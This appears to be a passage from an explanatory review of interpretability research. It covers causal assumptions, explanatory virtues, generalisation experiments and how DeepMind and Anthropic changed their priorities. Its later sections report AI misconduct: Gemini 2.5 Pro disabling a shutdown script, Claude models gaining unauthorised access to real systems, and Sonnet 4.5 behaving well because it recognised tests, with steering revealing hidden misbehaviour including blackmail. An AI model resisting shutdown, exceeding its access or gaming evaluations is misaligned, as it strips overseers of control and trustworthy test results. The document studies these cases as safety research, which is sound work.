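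A review of ten papers, including the IOI study, the ACDC paper and the Alpaca study, found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Six discussed them in part, and four did not mention them explicitly. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating what the claim assumes. Only two clearly kept the score and the assumptions apart, and both mainly criticise existing methods.

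Lin and Liu selected the ten papers by hand, and one person coded them all, so the counts do not show how common the problem is. Some of the codes also seem harsh. The audit records no attempt at falsification for the IOI study, which included a completeness test, or for the Alpaca study, which included checks on new prompts and a random model.

In a second check, two people independently coded each of 30 papers. They again found no dedicated section on assumptions, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract would rarely mention such a section, so this is weak evidence about the full papers. Between 19 and 26 papers used a score in place of an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

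When the coders judged whether each paper disclosed the assumptions, they agreed on only 57% of papers. Their kappa was 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but an unclear coding rule could also have caused the disagreement.

Lin and Liu's proposal doesn't depend on these counts. They want authors to say whether a claim is causal, number its assumptions, and name a test or possible finding that would count against each one. They also want authors to explain how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed. Economists already follow a similar convention. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the new sections could become boilerplate.

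### Simplicity and other virtues

Scientists also choose between explanations by qualities such as simplicity. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call such a quality an explanatory virtue if it makes an explanation more likely to be true. They mention studies by Chughtai and colleagues and by Stander and colleagues that proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model. Both explanations had seemed valid, and the field had no agreed way to choose between them.

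Several virtues could help:

- **Fruitfulness.** The explanation predicts data that were not available when researchers proposed it.
- **Unification.** It accounts for several observations together. For example, induction heads help to explain many different tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider circuit research weak in this respect, because it usually studies one circuit at a time.
- **Being hard to vary.** Nobody can easily adjust the explanation to fit awkward new data.
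- **Simplicity.** It says no more than it needs to.

They define the third virtue with a score:

score(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E)

An explanation E can be scored as log P(data | E) − k(E), where P(data | E) is the probability of the observations if E is correct and k(E) is the complexity of E. An explanation is hard to vary if every small edit lowers its score. Suppose someone believes that a neuron detects cats and cars, and then finds that it also responds to pool tables. They could add "and pool tables" to the description. If this raises log P(data | E) by 4 and k(E) by 10, the score falls by 6, so the addition is not worthwhile.

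The score depends on how one measures complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe three measures: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that can produce it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently.

Example:

One sparse autoencoder describes an activation with 20 features from a dictionary of 1,024, and another uses 15 features from a dictionary of 1,048,576. The second description is simpler when measured by the number of features, but the first is shorter in bits. Identifying each feature takes 10 bits with the first dictionary and 20 with the second, so the descriptions need 200 and 300 bits respectively, leaving aside the strengths of the features.

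Judging autoencoders by description length discourages ever larger dictionaries. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, it also helps avoid splitting features unnecessarily. They still consider the right measure of simplicity for interpretability an open question.

They are most hopeful about compact proofs, which combine accuracy and simplicity. Researchers use an explanation of a model to prove mathematically that the model's accuracy is at least a certain value. Running the model on every input gives its exact accuracy but takes the most computation. A good explanation allows a shorter proof while keeping the guaranteed minimum close to the true accuracy. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

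We cannot use simplicity to choose between h₁ and h₂ in the network with two copies. Swapping the units leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that treats them alike must give the two circuits the same rating. Choosing the simplest circuit can also give the wrong answer, because either unit alone is simpler than the correct pair. In a similar case from the IOI study, a circuit with half as many heads was more faithful than the full circuit but less complete.

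An ordinary training objective rewards a network for its outputs and does not penalise it for keeping a backup mechanism. Simplicity is therefore a better reason to choose between explanations that pass the same demanding intervention tests than to skip the tests.

### A checklist for judging a claim

A reader can assess a claim about a mechanism in this order:

1. **Identify the claim.** Note the behaviour, the range of inputs and the level of detail. "This head affects the answer" needs much less evidence than "this head adds x and y".
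2. **Check the behaviour.** Make sure that it is regular and that a simpler rule does not produce the same outputs.
3. **Look for interventions.** The researchers should have changed the part itself, by both restoring and removing it. They should also have removed it together with any likely backups.
4. **Compare with a null model.** The same method should score clearly worse on a random network or with shuffled labels.
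5. **Name the best rival.** Look for a test in which the two explanations predict different outputs, and check who was right.
6. **Keep any ties.** If no such test exists, accept only what the remaining explanations have in common, or state the assumption that favours one of them.
7. **Consider simplicity last.** Use it only to choose among explanations that have passed the earlier steps.

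## Judging an explanation by what it predicts and what it helps to fix

Most of the tests described so far measure what happens when researchers intervene inside a model. Someone deciding whether to release the model usually has other questions, such as how it will behave on inputs nobody has tried or how to stop it from doing something harmful. Researchers can also judge an explanation by how much it helps answer these questions.

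### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

In the main experiment of *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, researchers trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fit all the training strings:

- **Counting.** Accept a string if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones.
- **Nesting.** Accept it if, in addition, no parenthesis closes before it has opened.

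Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()". The counting rule also accepts "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, but the nesting rule rejects it because a parenthesis closes too early. The researchers kept such strings out of the training data and tested the trained models on 1,000 of them. Of the models, 24% accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 10% rejected at least nine in ten, as the nesting rule requires. The rest fell in between.

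The researchers then looked for a sign of the nesting rule in the attention heads, using only familiar strings. In "())", the number of opening minus closing parentheses after each symbol is 1, 0 and −1. The third position is a violation because more parentheses have closed than opened. A model outputs its answer at a marker after the last symbol. The researchers call a head hierarchical if, in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both violations and non-violations, its attention from this marker is higher for every violation than for every non-violation, or lower for every violation.

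No one-layer model had a hierarchical head. Of the two- and three-layer models that had one, 96% rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. About a third of the models that rejected most of these strings had no hierarchical head, so lacking the head is a weaker sign of how a model will treat the strings than having it.

The researchers also made predictions about models they had set aside. The scores below are AUROCs for identifying the models that follow the nesting rule (random guessing gives 0.5).

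| Information used | Training settings seen before | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If other models with the same settings are available, it is better to use settings such as the number of layers and ignore the heads. The heads become useful when the settings are new, because predictions from the settings alone are then hardly better than guessing.

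The five statistics include the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the end of the string. They require no theory about nesting, but they predicted slightly better than the hierarchical heads. The successful prediction is therefore only weak evidence that the researchers understood what the heads do.

### Heads that predict a rule without carrying it out

One might expect the hierarchical heads to carry out the nesting rule. To test this, the researchers made all heads spread their attention evenly over the preceding positions. The effect depended on which of two kinds of head a model had:

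- **Violation-detecting heads** always attend more to violations. Models with these heads became worse at rejecting the unfamiliar strings, so the heads seem to support the rule.
- **Sign-matching heads** attend to violations only if the string ends with too many closing parentheses, and otherwise to the other positions. Models with these heads became better at rejecting the unfamiliar strings, so the heads seem to work against the rule.

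This contrast appeared when the researchers classified heads by their attention on the unfamiliar strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers instead classified heads by their attention on familiar strings, as they had for the predictions, ablating either kind tended to weaken the nesting rule.

A second experiment, on 79 language models that turn statements into questions, gives a clearer case of prediction without causation. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary to the front ("Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"). A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary instead ("Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"). Both rules give the same answer on the training sentences.

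In 59 of the models, a head in the first three layers attended to the main auxiliary on at least 80% of familiar sentences. These models were more likely to follow the correct rule on unfamiliar sentences (AUROC 0.76). But ablating the heads changed the models' average accuracy on those sentences by less than one percentage point.

Such a head might be a by-product of learning the rule. Other parts of the model might also take over when the head is removed. In the parenthesis models, ablation reduced accuracy on familiar strings by an average of only 0.6% but had substantial effects on unfamiliar ones. Researchers who test a mechanism only on familiar inputs could therefore wrongly conclude that it is unimportant.

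Such predictions would be harder to make about a commercial model. The researchers could check across hundreds of small models that the heads were a reliable sign, and they knew in advance which rules to look for. They acknowledge that these conditions may not hold for real systems.

### DeepMind's case for measurable tasks

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why the company's interpretability team moved away from complete reverse engineering. The team now starts with a goal that matters for the safety of future AI systems, then looks for a proxy task that researchers can attempt on today's models and that has a measurable result.

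Example:

Suppose researchers want to find hidden goals in future systems. One group could train a current model to have a secret goal, and a second group, who do not know the goal, could try to discover it. This is a good proxy task if success would convince the researchers that they had come closer to doing the same in future systems.

The team mainly argues that researchers easily mislead themselves about their progress. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. The reconstruction error fell, but nobody knew how small it had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team says it learned far more from practical tasks, including those on which simple probes did better than SAEs.

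It also considers complete reverse engineering out of reach for now. SAEs still leave significant errors, and models often compensate when researchers remove a component. Modern models also write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so researchers would have to explain much more than a single pass through the network.

The team recommends trying the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it received a warning that it would be shut down before it had finished. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

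This result, obtained without looking inside the model, is good evidence that the conflict between the instructions mattered, and it provided a remedy. It does not completely rule out a weak tendency to avoid shutdown, since a clearer instruction might also override that tendency.

Proxy tasks can also mislead researchers. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a test full of such admissions and miss every lie that a model had planned more carefully. The team therefore recommends regularly checking whether a task still tracks the original goal. It thinks ambitious reverse engineering should continue, but that researchers should also demonstrate its value on tasks.

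### Replies from defenders of the ambitious goal

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes the resulting debate as one between pragmatic and ambitious interpretability and argues that both sides are partly right.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody can foresee the uses of a fundamental discovery, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. On this view, researchers who have to justify each project by its expected impact may never begin the most important ones. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small, practical steps.

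The history of the field offers the critics some support. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* points out that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers. Google DeepMind's post describes a project, supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, that began with the vague question of what a chat model's "Assistant" character is. The researchers explored for a month or two without a definite task before finding a direction for this character, which they could use to try to make a model more resistant to jailbreaks. DeepMind normally advises researchers to look for a measurable task after about two weeks. It regards Lindsey's team as an exception because the team has early access to new models and an unusually good sense of which questions are worth pursuing.

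A second objection is about incentives. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that work on a model's internals takes extra effort but has to compete with methods that don't look inside the model. The projects that continue are then the ones that beat a benchmark, whether or not they produced any understanding.

The strongest reply combines these objections with the older argument that researchers who can explain only part of a model cannot rule out a failure in the rest. Researchers can design a proxy task only for a problem they have thought of. Finding a secret goal planted by a colleague is good practice, but it doesn't show that the same method would find a kind of goal nobody has imagined.

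This is a good reason to keep some research free from immediate tasks, but a weaker reason to aim for a complete account, because induction heads and the Assistant direction were useful without a complete account of any large model. Defenders of that aim would still have to show that a complete account is achievable, or that getting closer to one makes hidden failures much less likely.

### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

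Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that this had changed substantially by December 2026. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months. It also studies how models think at different levels of abstraction. He gives several reasons:

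**Written reasoning may become less informative.** Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can learn less from the written reasoning of a model that can solve problems without it, even if the model isn't hiding anything. Monitoring activations could catch problems that never appear in the text.

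**Developers need to investigate misbehaviour.** Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking part in cybersecurity tests, and a mistake in the setup had given them access to the internet. Anthropic blames poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An investigator would want to know whether a model thought its target was part of the exercise or recognised it as real, because the same actions might need a different remedy in each case.

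**Developers want to anticipate the effects of training.** Training a model on one task can change its behaviour on others. After GPT-4o was trained to give bad advice about cars, for example, it suggested robbing a bank. The parenthesis experiment addressed a small version of this problem, which is how to predict from familiar inputs what a model will do on unfamiliar ones.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both moved towards practical work, but Lindsey's first reason limits some of DeepMind's advice. DeepMind solved the shutdown case by reading Gemini's reasoning. If future models write down less of what influences their decisions, this simple method will work less often and researchers will need internal evidence more.

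### A perfect safety score

In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. According to Google DeepMind, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. The score was therefore weak evidence of how it would behave when it did not suspect a test.

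Lindsey's team used steering to investigate. Researchers can get a steering vector by running a model on two contrasting prompts, for example one that describes a test and one that describes real use, and subtracting one set of activations from the other:

d = h_test − h_real

Steering the model away from d during a safety test should make it less likely to treat the situation as a test. Steering Sonnet 4.5 with a vector of this kind raised its rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to roughly 8%.

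The behavioural test alone had suggested that the problem was gone, but the internal intervention showed that it was not. The most effective tool was a simple steering vector made from a single pair of prompts. SAEs did not do better, despite years of research on them.

The 8% does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in ordinary use, because steering only partly removed the model's awareness of tests and the tests put it in unusual situations. Steering may also have had side effects. For instance, if the prompt about a test was more formal than the prompt about real use, subtracting d would also make the model treat its instructions as less formal.

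According to Google DeepMind, a core difficulty is verifying that such a change comes from test awareness. It also reports that several vectors completely stopped the model from remarking on the test without leading to blackmail. Stopping the remarks was therefore not enough to change the behaviour. Researchers should choose a vector by how well it reduces test awareness, and only then measure misbehaviour. Searching for the vector that caused the most misbehaviour would have been a mistake, because some vectors might make even a well-behaved model misbehave.

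Developers can also compare test results with real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study of models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly, reasoning about the test instead of the task. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so awareness of a test does not always make a model look safer. A model might ignore a warning because it infers that the test measures persistence. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use.

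Such a comparison measures what developers ultimately care about, without the side effects of steering. But the data are available only once people are using the model, and Anthropic wanted an answer before release.

Internal evidence has also helped in other investigations:

- **Hidden behaviour.** Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with access to NLAs did better than those with other tools, and could succeed even without the model's training data.
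- **Hidden knowledge.** Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous facts about cybersecurity. Poor test scores suggested that the facts were gone. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the facts instead of removing them, and individual neurons helped to reveal how.

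Simpler methods remain competitive for more routine work. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to detect harmful text, without further training. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Useful tools and correct explanations

An explanation is useful if it leads to better predictions or repairs than the simplest good alternative, but a useful explanation may still describe the mechanism incorrectly.

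People used to blame malaria on bad air from marshes, so they drained the marshes. The explanation was wrong, but draining reduced malaria because the mosquitoes that spread it breed in standing water. Someone who relied on the same explanation to choose a new measure could have chosen one that didn't work, such as masking the smell with perfume.

Steering against test awareness could be similar, because the vector might represent only how artificial a prompt looks. Šekrst and Geld raised the same doubt about NLAs. As long as most tests look artificial, subtracting the vector would work in either case. But a model might recognise a very realistic test because it had read about the scenario in its training data. Subtracting the vector might then have no effect, and developers who trusted its label could take another score of 0% as proof that the model was safe.

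A correct explanation may have no practical use. The Clock algorithm explains in detail how a small network adds two numbers, but anyone can look up the network's answer to every possible question without it. An explanation may also add little to what people already know. In the parenthesis experiment, the training settings were a better guide than the attention heads whenever similar models were available.

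An accurate explanation of a serious problem may not change how to fix it. If researchers traced every step by which Gemini 2.5 Pro weighed its two instructions, they would learn a great deal about the model. But they would still only need to add a sentence to the prompt to stop it from disabling the shutdown script in that test.
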